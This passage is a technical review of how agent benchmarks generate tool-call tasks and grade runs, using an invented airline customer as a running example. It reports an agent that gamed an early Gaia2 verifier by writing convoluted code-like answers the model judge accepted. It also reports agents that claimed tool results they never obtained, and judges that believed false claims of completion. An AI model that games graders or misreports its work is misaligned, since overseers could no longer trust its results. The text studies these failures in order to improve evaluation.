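| `get_reservation` | 3 | 1 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 2.28 | 32% | 26% |
| `get_weather` | 1 | 2 | 0.106 | 0.250 | 0.42 | 6% | 2% |
| `find_reservations` | 0 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.488 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

For `cancel_reservation`, S⁺ is 6.1/10.4 and S⁻ is 1.1/8.4. The implausible examples matter most for `get_weather`. At T = 1, it would have an 11% chance based on the plausible counts alone, but its two implausible examples reduce this to 6%.

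Training starts with the sequences from an existing benchmark and continues for 3,000 attempts, each assessed by the judge. In the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences made by choosing tools at random and 86.7% of those from the trained sampler. A sampler trained only on the existing benchmark's sequences reached 16.7%, so most of the improvement came from the repeated sampling and judging. All three percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the samples were small. The same kind of judge was also used for both training and scoring, and no person checked whether the accepted sequences were realistic.

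### From sequences to tasks

TASTE draws 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls and has to reduce them to the size of the benchmark, for example 50 for the airline. To compare two sequences, it adds up the cost of the cheapest set of edits that turns one into the other. Inserting or deleting a tool costs 1. Replacing a tool costs less if the new one is similar, as these edits to the sequence `find_reservations`, `get_reservation`, `cancel_reservation` show:

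| Edit | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `get_reservation` with `get_weather` | 0.33 | both read, same first word |
| Replace `get_reservation` with `find_reservations` | 0.66 | both read, different first word |
| Replace `cancel_reservation` with `get_weather` | 1 | one writes, one reads |
| Delete `get_reservation` | 1 | deletion |

The ordinary edit distance would add 1 for each of these. Keren and colleagues found that it grouped together sequences with different purposes, while the weighted version gave more coherent groups. But the weights depend on how developers named the tools. They make sense for two tools that search for different types of flight, but they also treat a tool that gets a weather report as a close substitute for one that gets a booking record, because both names start with "get".

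K-medoids clustering then divides the pool into one group for each task the benchmark needs. It represents each group by its most central sequence, which makes unusual sequences less likely to enter the benchmark. The judge checks each representative again, and if it rejects one, the nearest acceptable sequence in the group replaces it.

Two model calls turn a sequence of tool calls into a task. The first invents a customer, a reason for each tool call and its arguments, and writes detailed instructions for the simulated user. The second writes the database records that the tool calls need. For a sequence with two look-ups and a cancellation, the first might invent Dana, who wants to compare two trips before cancelling one, and the second would add bookings A1 and B2. A program then runs the reference calls, and TASTE accepts the task only if an agent given partial hints can also complete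 it.

At this stage the simulated user is cooperative and states everything clearly. Three more model calls make the task harder. The first plans a way to mislead the agent on each write call, choosing from a catalogue of tricks. The second adds decoy records, such as a similar booking that the rules do not allow the agent to change. The third rewrites the user's instructions to exploit the decoys. The reference calls and their arguments stay the same.

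Dana's records might gain a second Denver booking, D4, for a trip she has already taken. Her instructions might tell her to ask the agent to cancel "my Denver trip", insist on D4 at first, and accept A1 once the agent explains the problem. In the correct final state, still only A1 has changed. The user must eventually accept the correct booking, or the task would be impossible. If a hardened task fails its checks repeatedly, TASTE tries a milder version and, if necessary, keeps the cooperative one.

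### What the generated tasks measured

Keren and colleagues used TASTE to make 278 new tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench, and compared them with a corrected version of the original tasks. Generation cost $725, or about $2.60 per task. Newer models have since replaced all six of the agents they tested, but the comparison still shows what the method does to a benchmark. These are the single-run success rates for Gemini-3-Flash, with each of two models playing the user:

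| Domain | Gemini-3-Flash as user: original | New | GPT-5.2 as user: original | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 72% | 34% | 82% | 56% |
| Retail | 88% | 44% | 87% | 55% |
| Telecom | 90% | 55% | 94% | 61% |

The paper summarises this as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. Its first range leaves out the 72% in the airline domain, as Keren and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.28 is the pass^3 result for the airline domain with GPT-5.2 as the user, not a single-run score. With the 72% included and only single-run scores compared, the fall is from 72–94% to 34–61%, which is still large. Most other agents also did worse. Of the 33 single-run comparisons, only two showed no drop: DeepSeek-3.1 stayed at 47% in one retail setting, and Qwen-32B rose from 28% to 31% in one telecom setting.

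The new tasks also use more varied combinations of tools. One measure is the ratio of distinct to total short tool sequences, averaged over lengths of two to six tools. It rose by 111% in the airline domain (from 0.37 to 0.78), 67% in retail and 87% in telecom. The average edit distance between airline tasks rose by 124%, partly because their references grew from about 3 calls to 11, and longer sequences can differ in more places.

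Final-state grading does not require an agent to make all these calls. Only three of the ten calls in one airline reference change the records, so an agent could skip the request for a list of airports and still pass. Successful agents used varied sequences. The same measure of variety rose from 0.43 to 0.80 when Keren and colleagues took the shortest successful run for each airline task.

Asking a newer model for sequences gave less variety than using TASTE's sampler. Keren and colleagues compared 100 airline sequences from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with 100 from the sampler. Luna produced 56 distinct sequences and scored 0.49 on the variety measure, while TASTE produced 68 and scored 0.84. The comparison is incomplete because they did not check how plausible either set was, and a sampler can easily increase variety by combining tools that nobody would use together.

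### Does the request ask for those calls?

A correct sequence of calls doesn't guarantee a valid task. Suppose the calls look up all three of Dana's bookings and then cancel B2, which is her trip to Chicago and the cheapest of the three. "Cancel my cheapest trip" fits these calls well. "Cancel my trip to Chicago" leads to the same cancellation, but the agent has no reason to look up the other prices, so a grader that compares calls could fail a correct run. "Cancel one of my trips" is too vague even for a grader that checks only the final state. Replaying the reference calls wouldn't reveal either problem, because the calls run the same way whichever request is used.

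To prevent such mismatches, TASTE's prompt requires a scenario in which no other order of calls would complete the request. This can make the scenario artificial. In one retail task, a customer asks for the list of product categories, asks to see it again in case she missed something, and then asks a third time because she accidentally closed it. The scenario most likely includes these repeats because the sampled sequence contained the same tool three times.

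The hardened version of that task mentions the product categories only once, but its reference calls have not changed, so they still include look-ups that the customer no longer asks for. Because these look-ups only read data, they don't affect final-state grading, but they would matter if anyone graded the full list of calls. Measures of variety based on the references also count these unneeded look-ups.

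### Harder for a good reason?

Most of the added difficulty seems to come from the misleading details rather than the unusual combinations of tools. The best evidence is a smaller experiment with AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate apps without a simulated user. On 50 new tasks built from sampled sequences, four agents scored between 84% and 86% before hardening and between 50% and 60% afterwards. Three of the four had scored between 75% and 88% on 24 of the original AppWorld tasks, so the new sequences alone did not make the test harder for them. Hardening with a Gemini model also cut success rates by 36% to 55% in the airline and retail domains.

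Real customers forget booking numbers, misremember their membership level and ask for refunds they are not due. An agent that changes the wrong booking because a customer described it vaguely has made a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 11% of its score in the airline and telecom domains, so a careful agent can handle many of these situations. But TASTE's instructions require at least one trick for every write call, and five to seven tricks in tasks with more than ten calls. A score on such tasks measures how an agent copes with customers who keep misleading it, and may greatly underestimate how well the agent would do with ordinary ones.

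The scores can also depend on which model plays the difficult customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini-3-Flash 49% to 34% when Gemini played the user, but lost 34% to 56% when GPT-5.2 played the user. On the original tasks, Gemini-3-Flash scored higher in both cases. With only 50 airline tasks, chance could explain part of the reversal. The reversal is still a reason to test with more than one simulated user before ranking agents, and to report scores on the cooperative and hardened versions separately.

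Dong and colleagues made harder versions of two existing benchmarks by sampling longer chains of tool calls that cross more services. Scores fell by up to 38.2 points, and on one of the benchmarks the agents averaged 56 to 61 tool calls, up from 27 to 44. Three experts reviewed every candidate task, and a task was included only if at least two approved it. This review makes faulty tasks a less likely explanation for the drop, but some of the drop could come from differences in set-up, since the scores on the original versions came from published results.

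Keren and colleagues did a narrower human check, examining the 15 tasks that no combination of agent and simulated user they tested had solved (one in airline, seven in retail and seven in telecom). They judged all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the agents. These were the right tasks to check first, but Keren and colleagues were judging their own benchmark, and the check covered only about 5% of the tasks. It would have missed a task with a wrong reference if even one agent had made the same mistake and passed.

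## What should count as the correct answer?

The leftover look-ups in TASTE's hardened retail task matter only if the grader compares every call. Anyone who generates reference calls therefore still has to decide how much of them an agent must reproduce.

References range from a complete list of tool calls to a few points that a model judge checks for. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a general shift from checking the syntax of a call to checking the state it leaves behind. Stricter references tend to fail good runs that took another route, and looser ones tend to pass bad runs.

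### Four runs of the airline task

Suppose the airline's server has the `list_trips` shortcut from the MCPEval example and a tool `restore_reservation(id)`, which makes a cancelled booking active again. Four agents attempt Dana's task, which is to cancel the Denver trip (A1) and say what the other two cost together:

| Run | Tool calls | What the agent tells Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Expected path | `find_reservations`, `get_reservation` for A1, B2 and C3, cancel A1 | Denver is cancelled, the others cost $325 |
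| Different path | `list_trips`, cancel A1 | the same |
| Mistake and repair | the same four look-ups, cancel B2, restore B2, cancel A1 | the same |
| No action | none | "Everything is taken care of." |

In the first three runs, the agent asks Dana to confirm the Denver cancellation before it changes anything. These are the verdicts under five kinds of reference, from the strictest to the loosest:

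| Reference | Expected path | Different path | Mistake and repair | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five calls of the expected path | Pass | Fail: `list_trips` is not on the list | Fail: two extra calls | Fail: no calls |
| The one write call | Pass | Pass: same write call | Fail: three write calls instead of one | Fail: no write call |
| The final records | Pass | Pass: same records | Pass: same records | Fail: A1 is still active |
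| Conditions: A1 cancelled, nothing else changed | Pass | Pass: both hold | Pass: B2 is active again at the end | Fail: A1 is still active |
| Key points for a model judge | Pass | Pass: all points met | Probably pass, unless a point rules out other cancellations | Should fail, but the judge may believe the agent |

The different path is a correct solution, so checking it against the complete call list wrongly fails it. The repaired run is harder to judge. Dana ends up with what she wanted, but at a real airline somebody else might have taken her Chicago seat in the meantime. A test of whether agents complete the task could reasonably pass this run, but a test of whether they can be trusted with live bookings should fail it.

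No-action runs do happen in practice. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the test software accepted the answer and never ran the call.

Doing nothing can also be the correct outcome. Suppose Dana asks only for the cancellation, and her fare doesn't allow it. The correct list of write calls is then empty, and the correct final records are the same as the starting ones. An agent that crashes immediately would pass any check based only on write calls or records. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, includes tasks where the right response is to call nothing. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable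 Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can do well on these by failing to respond. In Dana's case, a grader could guard against this by also requiring the agent to tell her why it refused.

### Comparing every call

BFCL is the best-known test that compares an agent's calls with a list. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, convert each call into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the code's structure and drops its layout, so `cancel_reservation(id="A1")` and `cancel_reservation( id = 'A1' )` give the same tree. A program then checks the function, its parameters and their types against the reference. The method can cover thousands of functions because the program doesn't need to run them. *Notation Matters* (2026) considers BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because the comparison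 always gives the same result and involves no model judge.

The comparison can allow for some harmless differences. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a checker for BFCL that sorts the keys of structured arguments, puts numbers into a standard form and ignores the order of calls where order doesn't matter. For example, if a user asks for the weather in Denver and Miami, the agent can look up either city first.

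Call lists work well for requests like this one, where the available tools leave only one sensible set of calls. Longer tasks usually have several. For its multi-turn tasks, BFCL instead compares the state of the environment, such as a simulated file system, and the model's responses with a reference after each turn. Both must be right on every turn. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025), which used 197 of these tasks, notes that this allows different ways of reaching the same state.

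Call lists are convenient for a generation pipeline because any recorded run already contains one. But the list also reflects how the model that made the run tends to call tools, as o3's low matching scores on MCPEval suggested.

### Comparing only the calls that change something

A look-up doesn't change the records, so a grader can ignore it. The reference for Dana's task then shrinks from five calls to one, and an agent can gather the information in any way.

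Meta's *Gaia2* benchmark (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) works this way, testing agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its reference calls don't specify how an agent finds information, so they remain valid when the environment changes. The researchers took 160 of the 800 original scenarios and made two new versions of each. In one, tools fail at random and irrelevant events occur, such as spam emails arriving. In the other, the agent has to work through other agents instead of using the apps directly. This added 320 scenarios without any new reference calls.

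*ARE* (2025), Meta's paper on the platform that runs Gaia2, gives two reasons for comparing write calls instead of final states. First, comparing a sequence of write calls amounts to comparing the state after every change, so the grader can distinguish an agent that put a calendar event in the right place the first time from one that put it in the wrong place and then moved it. Second, a list of write calls is easier for people to read and write than a list of differences between two databases.

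The comparison has to catch extra calls as well as missing ones. τ²-bench offers a check called action matching, which tests only whether every reference call appears somewhere in the run. By itself, this check would pass the repaired run, but it would also pass an agent that cancelled all three of Dana's bookings. Gaia2 avoids this by requiring the same number of calls to each write tool as in the reference.

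### Comparing the final state

In τ-bench, the stored write calls serve only to produce the expected final database. Yao and colleagues calculate the score of a run as

r = r_action × r_output.

Each factor is 1 if its check succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a run must pass both checks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the same two requirements for the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench.

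This rule needs no model judge and accepts any route to the right result. But the task must have only one right result, and ensuring this can require a surprisingly detailed instruction. One of Yao and colleagues' retail customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, so her instruction adds that she prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to know how much each would save. The reference is a single call that returns the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

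Incidental details can also cause false rejections. If the airline recorded the time of each cancellation, no two runs would end with identical records, and the grader would have to ignore that field.

### Checking conditions on the state

A grader can instead check a list of conditions that the final state must meet, which is useful when several outcomes are acceptable. If Dana asked to move her Miami trip to any morning flight next week, a grader that compared the result with a single stored final state would accept only one of those flights. It could accept all of them by checking that the new flight leaves before noon on any day next week.

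The telecom tasks in τ²-bench use only such conditions. The simulated customer has tools for operating a phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A task might start with airplane mode on, and the grader might check at the end that the phone's service status is "connected". The benchmark's designers wrote small building blocks, each containing a fault, the calls that fix it and the condition that shows it is fixed. A program combined these into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The grader for a combined task checks the conditions from each of its building blocks, so it didn't have to be written separately.

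Conditions for less regular tasks take more work. In *MCPMark*, each task has its own checking script, averaging about 210 lines of code. An AI agent drafted each script, and an expert refined it. The expert also altered the final environment by hand to make sure the script recognised both successes and failures. *ARE* warns that scripts for tasks built from templates have to anticipate many unusual cases, such as two contacts with the same name.

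The main risk is leaving something out. If a script checks only that A1 is cancelled, an agent that cancels all of Dana's trips will pass. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, have a general solution. Their benchmark has 224 tasks in working copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program saves all the records before and after each run and lists what the agent added, deleted or changed. Each condition then describes an expected change. In simplified form, the condition for Dana's task would be:

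```json
{
  "diff_type": "updated",
  "entity": "reservations",
  "where": { "id": "A1", "status": "cancelled" },
  "expected_count": 1
}
```

The grader also applies what Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world rule. Every change must match a condition or involve only fields that the task's authors have marked as unimportant, such as the time of the last update. A run with n conditions passes if

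clean × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ = 1,

where "clean" is 1 if there are no unexplained changes, and each a is 1 if its condition holds. The benchmark also awards partial credit, but any unexplained change reduces it to zero. An agent that meets eight out of ten conditions and deletes an unrelated file gets nothing.

The repaired airline run passes even this rule, because B2 is the same before and after. But if the airline restored the Chicago trip under a new number, the program would find a change to B2 and an additional record, and the run would fail.

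In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the whole final database to match the expected one, so a change to an unrelated record would fail the check. Pysklo and colleagues' claim that τ-bench doesn't notice such changes therefore seems mistaken. The advantage of Agent-Diff is that it gives similar protection without requiring one exact final state. Its conditions also fit into a generation pipeline. Language models wrote them together with the requests and, for some tasks, the starting data, and people then reviewed them.

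### Giving a judge key points

All the rules so far need a correct outcome that the author can specify in advance. For a task like "summarise today's news and save it as a PDF", the right content changes every day. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *LiveMCPBench*, a benchmark of 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. Many of the tasks depend on changing information. The team rejected matching against reference calls because the outcomes change and several sequences of calls can be equally good.

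Each of their tasks has a list of key points, which are subtasks or intermediate results that a successful run must include. For Dana's task, they might be to find her bookings, cancel the Denver one and report $325. Three students proposed tasks, completed them with the tools and wrote down the key points as they went, and three others checked the results. Only 95 of the 300 proposed tasks survived. The verdict on a run is

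J = Evaluator(T, P, A, D),

where T is the task, P the key points, A the agent's trajectory and D the descriptions of the tools. The evaluator is a language model that answers "success" or "failure".

The judge can accept an unexpected route and an answer that nobody could have written down beforehand. It can also read the whole run, so it could in principle notice that an agent cancelled the wrong booking and restored it. But the key points don't cover how to treat something they leave out, so the judge has to decide whether such a run passes. The judge may also believe an agent that is wrong about its own work. Mo and colleagues' default judge agreed with people on roughly four runs in five. When they classified its mistakes, they found that in 45% of them the judge had accepted the agent's false assumption that it had finished or that it had information it lacked.

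### How the Gaia2 verifier combines programs and a model

Many write calls contain both parts that need an exact check and parts that can vary. An email must go to the right address, but there are countless ways to word it. The grader in Gaia2, called the ARE Verifier, uses ordinary code for the exact parts and a language model for the rest. Its reference is a set of write calls, with links that show which calls must come before others. Froger and colleagues describe the procedure, which amounts to these steps:

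1. Discard the agent's read calls. Count how often the agent called each write tool, and fail the run if any count differs from the reference.
2. Sort the reference calls so that each one comes after the calls it depends on.
3. Take the reference calls in that order. For each, look for an agent call to the same tool that has not already been matched.
4. Compare the arguments of the two calls. A program requires identifiers and other rigid values to be identical. A language model judges whether free text is equivalent, using the user's request and guidelines for that tool.
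5. Check the order. Every call that the reference call depends on must already have a match, and that match must come earlier in the agent's run.
6. Check the timing, if the reference specifies a delay of more than one second. The agent's call may come up to 5 seconds before the specified time or 25 seconds after it.
7. Pass the run if every reference call has a match, and fail it otherwise.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to cancel her Denver trip and then email her sister Mara and her friend Joe that it's off. The reference has one cancellation and two emails, and each email depends on the cancellation but not on the other email. The agent cancels A1, writes to Joe and then writes to Mara. The counts match. When the verifier looks for Mara's email, the address rules out the message to Joe, and the model confirms that the message to Mara says the trip is off. The run passes because both emails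 came after the cancellation and their order relative to each other doesn't matter. If the agent had written to Joe before cancelling, the run would have failed the order check. If Dana had wanted Joe's email sent exactly three minutes after the cancellation, the agent would have had to send it between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after cancelling.

In scenarios with several turns, the verifier runs at the end of each turn, when the agent messages the user, and the next turn starts only if the agent passes. Checking each turn could catch an agent that cancels Dana's trip without asking her, which final-state grading misses. The reference for the first turn would contain a question to Dana and no cancellation, so an immediate cancellation would fail the count.

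Kovalenko and Redchych detect missing confirmations without a reference for each task. Every tool in their simulated environment is labeled by whether it only calculates something, reads records, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. A program replays the run and checks that the user confirmed each irreversible call. The same rule applies to every task, so a pipeline doesn't have to generate it, but the rule doesn't check whether the agent chose the right booking.

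### The assumption of a single solution

The ARE Verifier treats only one set of write calls as correct for each task. If the reference sends a message with the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails, even if the user wouldn't care which app the agent used. In Dana's example, an agent that sent a single email to both Mara and Joe would fail at the first count, because the reference has two emails.

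Gaia2 depends on its scenarios to make this assumption true. People wrote the scenarios and their reference calls under guidelines that stressed precise instructions, and independent annotators validated each scenario over several rounds. A graphical editor flagged structural mistakes, such as an event with no link to the rest of the scenario, and made the work about five times faster. The researchers describe it as a challenge to write precise instructions that still sound natural and don't give away the solution.

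A pipeline that generates tasks would have to meet the same standard, and replaying the reference calls cannot rule out other solutions. To find them, it could run several different agents on the task and examine the runs that reach the right result with different write calls. If these alternatives are acceptable, either the request needs to be more specific or the task needs a looser kind of reference.

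### How well the verifier performed

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs by agents based on various models, which people had labelled by hand as successes or failures. For comparison, they gave the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt and let it decide alone:

| Grader | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
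| Same model judging alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A precision of 0.53 means that nearly half the runs the model passed were failures. The figures imply that about 31% of the 450 runs succeeded, so the model alone passed about a third of the failed runs, while the verifier passed fewer than 1%. Since both used the same model, the improvement must come from dividing the work between the model and code. In the verifier, the model only makes judgements such as whether two emails mean the same thing, and code does the counting, matching and ordering.

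The researchers had adjusted the prompts for Llama. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead, agreement fell only to 0.96 and precision to 0.98. But recall fell to 0.89, which means the verifier rejected 11% of successful runs instead of 5%.

These results may not reflect mistakes in the references. The annotators labelled each run with the verdict expected from the verifier. If they followed the verifier's rules, rejecting a run for a harmless switch from Chats to Messages would count as correct. The test would then show that the verifier applies its references accurately, but not that the references include every good solution. People wrote all the references, so the 0.98 may not hold for references from an automatic pipeline.

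The researchers discovered a weakness in an early version of the verifier only when they used it to train agents, rewarding each run that passed. In the search tasks, the only write call is the message with the final answer, so the verdict depends almost entirely on how the language model judges that message. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code-like text. In one message, the agent said it would name the contact with whom the user had the most meetings, but it wrote a long tangle of conditional statements instead of a name, and the language model accepted it. The researchers added a check on the general style of the agent's messages, which stopped the exploit in later training. They had also tested the verifier on deliberately altered reference calls, but they acknowledge that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody has anticipated.

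### When the stored answer is wrong

Gurram combined several kinds of reference in one grader for simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A run counts as correct only if it passes four checks:

- The agent ran all the required calls, including read calls.
- Their arguments were right.
- The successful write calls were exactly the expected ones.
- The values in the agent's answer came from the correct tool results.

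The grading uses no language model. Requiring particular read calls is less of a problem here than for most agents, because each domain has only three tools and there is rarely another way to get the same information.

The answers originally stored with these tasks were often only descriptions, such as "Event deleted". An earlier grader accepted a response if it contained the beginning of the description or one of its first few longer words. For "Event deleted", any response containing "event" would pass, whether or not the agent had deleted anything. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with the earlier grader and 5.6% with the new one.

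The tasks also came with stored reference calls, but in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could check, these contradicted the request. In many cases, the program that generated the task had chosen random values separately for the request and the reference. For example, a user might ask for a five-day forecast when the reference call was for three days. Other references left out a condition in the request, such as buying a product only if it was in stock. Gurram therefore wrote rules that work out the required calls from the request.

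These faulty references affected the agents' scores far more than any detail of the grading did. Gurram varied 20 choices in the grader one at a time, such as how it compared times and how many of the required values an answer had to contain. None changed the agents' average accuracy of 46.8% by more than 2.7 points, whereas going back to the stored reference calls lowered it to 27.5%.

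## How do automatic checks decide whether a generated task is valid?

Pipelines combine several checks to catch faulty tasks before they enter a test. Programs inspect and run the reference calls, and language models compare the calls with the user's request. Some pipelines also have an agent attempt the task. Running the calls is not enough, because a call for a three-day forecast runs without an error even if the user asked for five days, as in some of the tasks that Gurram corrected.

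### The checks in APIGen-MT

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, describe an unusually full set of checks. Their pipeline, built at Salesforce, makes training conversations from the airline and retail services of τ-bench. Its first half produces what a test would need: an instruction for the simulated user, the reference calls and the information that the agent must report. A model drafts these from a sample of the tools, the company's rules, some database records and a description of a customer. Each draft then goes through four checks:

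1. **Format.** A program checks that no part of the draft is missing and that every call is valid JSON, the format in which models write tool calls.
2. **Execution.** The program runs each reference call in the simulated service and lists the resulting changes to the database.
3. **Policy.** The program runs a set of unit tests, which are small pieces of code that each check one of the company's rules, on the record of those calls.
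4. **Committee.** Several language models score the draft, and a majority vote settles each score.

The policy tests can find conflicts between calls that are harmless on their own. Suppose Dana's airline lets a customer cancel only one booking a day. A test for this rule could look like this:

```python
def test_one_cancellation_per_day(calls):
    cancelled = [c for c in calls if c.name == "cancel_reservation"]
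    assert len(cancelled) <= 1
```

A draft that cancels both A1 and B2 would run without an error but fail this test. The tests check only the reference calls. They cannot check whether an agent asks Dana to confirm, because no conversation exists yet.

Each committee member reads the instruction, the reference calls, the tool descriptions and the list of database changes. It gives 0 or 1 for each of four criteria:

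- correctness: the calls do what the instruction asks
- completeness: the instruction has enough detail, and the calls cover all of it
- satisfaction: the expected outputs answer the user's questions
- creativity: the scenario is plausible and not trivial

The pipeline accepts a draft if its average score is above a set threshold. This rule is questionable for making tests, because a creative task with the wrong reference calls could pass if three points out of four were enough. Correctness needs to be a separate requirement.

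Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. If three models each misjudge 20% of drafts independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all misjudge the same drafts, it is wrong 20% of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 both to write and to check the tasks, so some shared mistakes are likely.

When a draft fails, another model turns the errors and criticisms into advice, and the first model revises the draft. The first model gets up to three rounds of feedback for retail tasks and five for airline tasks. With this feedback, 70% of tasks eventually passed, compared with 28% without it. Prabhakar and colleagues do not give separate rates for the four checks.

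Some of the rise in acceptance from 28% to 70% may come from bad drafts getting more chances to pass. If a committee wrongly accepted 20% of bad drafts, and a model submitted three bad drafts in a row, at least one would pass about half the time. Useful feedback also has to identify which part of the draft is wrong. *RODS* (2026), another pipeline for training data, has a model first decide whether the fault is in the request or in the reference calls, because rewording the request can't fix wrong reference calls.

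*SCALECUA* (2026) measured what each part of such a loop contributes, in a pipeline that writes desktop computer tasks together with their grading programs. With the full loop, 94.5% of the grading programs ran. Removing the model that reviews them lowered this rate by 32.2%, removing the agent that repairs them by 16.4%, and removing the rule-based checks by 8.3%. These figures don't measure how many of the programs graded correctly.

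Prabhakar and colleagues also build longer tasks by joining several accepted ones for the same customer. They rerun the policy tests on the combined calls, since these might both return and cancel the same order. A model then writes a single instruction for the combined task, and the committee reviews it.

### How much each check removes

An earlier Salesforce pipeline, *APIGen* (2024), does have separate counts. It made simpler training examples, each with a single request and no conversation, and it checked format, execution and agreement with the request, but not company policy. Each model wrote 40,000 drafts. The results for three of them, all long out of date, were:

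| | DeepSeek-V2-Chat | Mixtral-8x22B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed format check | 817 | 1,680 | 4,311 |
| Failed execution check | 3,359 | 5,073 | 15,496 |
| Failed comparison with request | 2,165 | 6,863 | 6,424 |
| Passed all three | 33,659 (84%) | 26,384 (66%) | 13,769 (34%) |

Running the calls removed the most drafts for two of the three models. The model that compared the calls with the request still rejected 6%, 21% and 32% of the drafts whose calls ran successfully. Three people inspected 600 examples that had passed every check, all written by the two stronger models. They found problems in 28 of them (4.7%), such as a wrong argument value or an unnecessary call. The rate could well be higher for long conversational tasks, which leave more room for mistakes.

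The final check also removed the most tasks in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026). Two rounds of running the generated code removed 94 of the initial 1,200 tasks, and a final check of whether the evaluation results made sense removed another 194.

A pipeline that never runs its calls has to check them against the tool schemas. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) tested such a check on 44 deliberately damaged trajectories and caught 43. The first version caught only 57% to 80%, before the developers fixed how it handled types and some parameter definitions. Wrong values that fit the schema still pass. *Quality Matters* (2024) applied automated metrics to two early training sets, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, and found that more than a third of the examples in each had parameters that did not properly match the request.

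### What can pass every check

These drafts of Dana's task show what each check in APIGen-MT can catch:

| Fault in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The reference call lacks a closing bracket | Fails the format check |
| The call cancels Z9, which does not exist | Fails the execution check |
| The calls cancel A1 and B2 on the same day | Fails the policy test |
| Dana asks to cancel Denver, but the call cancels B2 | Passes the programs, but the committee should reject it |
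| Dana asks to cancel "my trip" without saying which, and the call cancels A1 | Passes the programs, and the committee may miss it |

The last draft should lose a point for completeness because its instruction leaves out a detail. The committee members may miss this because they read the instruction next to the reference call, which contains that detail. They may see that cancelling A1 would fulfil the request but overlook that an agent would have no reason to choose it.

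The second half of APIGen-MT might not expose the problem either. GPT-4o attempts each accepted task up to three times with a simulated user, and the pipeline keeps the conversations that end in the expected state with the expected answer. This stage had a success rate of 67%. If the agent asks Dana which trip she means and the simulated user picks one of the three at random, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three attempts ends with A1 cancelled. That conversation is good training data, because Dana names the Denver trip and the agent cancels it. But if the same task were used as a test, about two-thirds of the agents that did exactly what Dana told them would fail.

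Missing details can also be deliberate. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) build a complete reference call and then leave a required argument out of the request. For example, "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" has no destination. They record the omission and use the example to teach models not to make a call yet. If another pipeline left out the destination by accident and kept the full call as its reference, a single-turn test would fail every agent that asked where the user wanted to go.

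Running the reference solution also tests only one way of doing the task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a language model on command-line and other tasks, calls such runs necessary but not sufficient. Some of its generated tasks were meant to make an agent study a program from the outside, but the agent could simply open the program's file and take it apart. Running the reference solution doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the solution doesn't use it. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) therefore labels a task "oracle-passed" when its reference solution satisfies the grader, and "accepted" only after further checks that the grader matches the instruction.

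Several pipelines look for alternative solutions. Greenstein and colleagues include in each example some tools that an agent should not use, and a model removes any of these that could fulfil the request by itself. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) presents a benchmark of 300 conversations with unreliable or badly documented tools. Its developers discarded conversations whose calls did not run, had human experts review the rest, and then used trial runs by Claude Sonnet 4 to find unintended solutions. Trial runs can find only the alternatives that the chosen agent tries, so a different agent may still find another.

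### Having an agent attempt the task with hints

An agent completing a task is the strongest automatic evidence that the task can be done. Keren and colleagues make this the last of six checks in TASTE. Four rule-based checks first confirm that every argument has a value, every record exists, the database has the right structure, and the reference calls run. A language model then compares the instructions with the company's policy. Finally, an agent talks to the simulated user and must reach the expected final state.

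The agent gets two attempts, with the reference calls as hints. The calls are shuffled, and 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up, are hidden. Keren and colleagues reasoned that an agent with the complete calls could copy them without paying attention to the user, while an agent with no hints might fail a valid task because it was difficult.

Each tool in Dana's task takes one argument, so rounding up hides all of them. The hints might be:

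```text
get_reservation(id=????)
cancel_reservation(id=????)
find_reservations(user_id=????)
get_reservation(id=????)
get_reservation(id=????)
```

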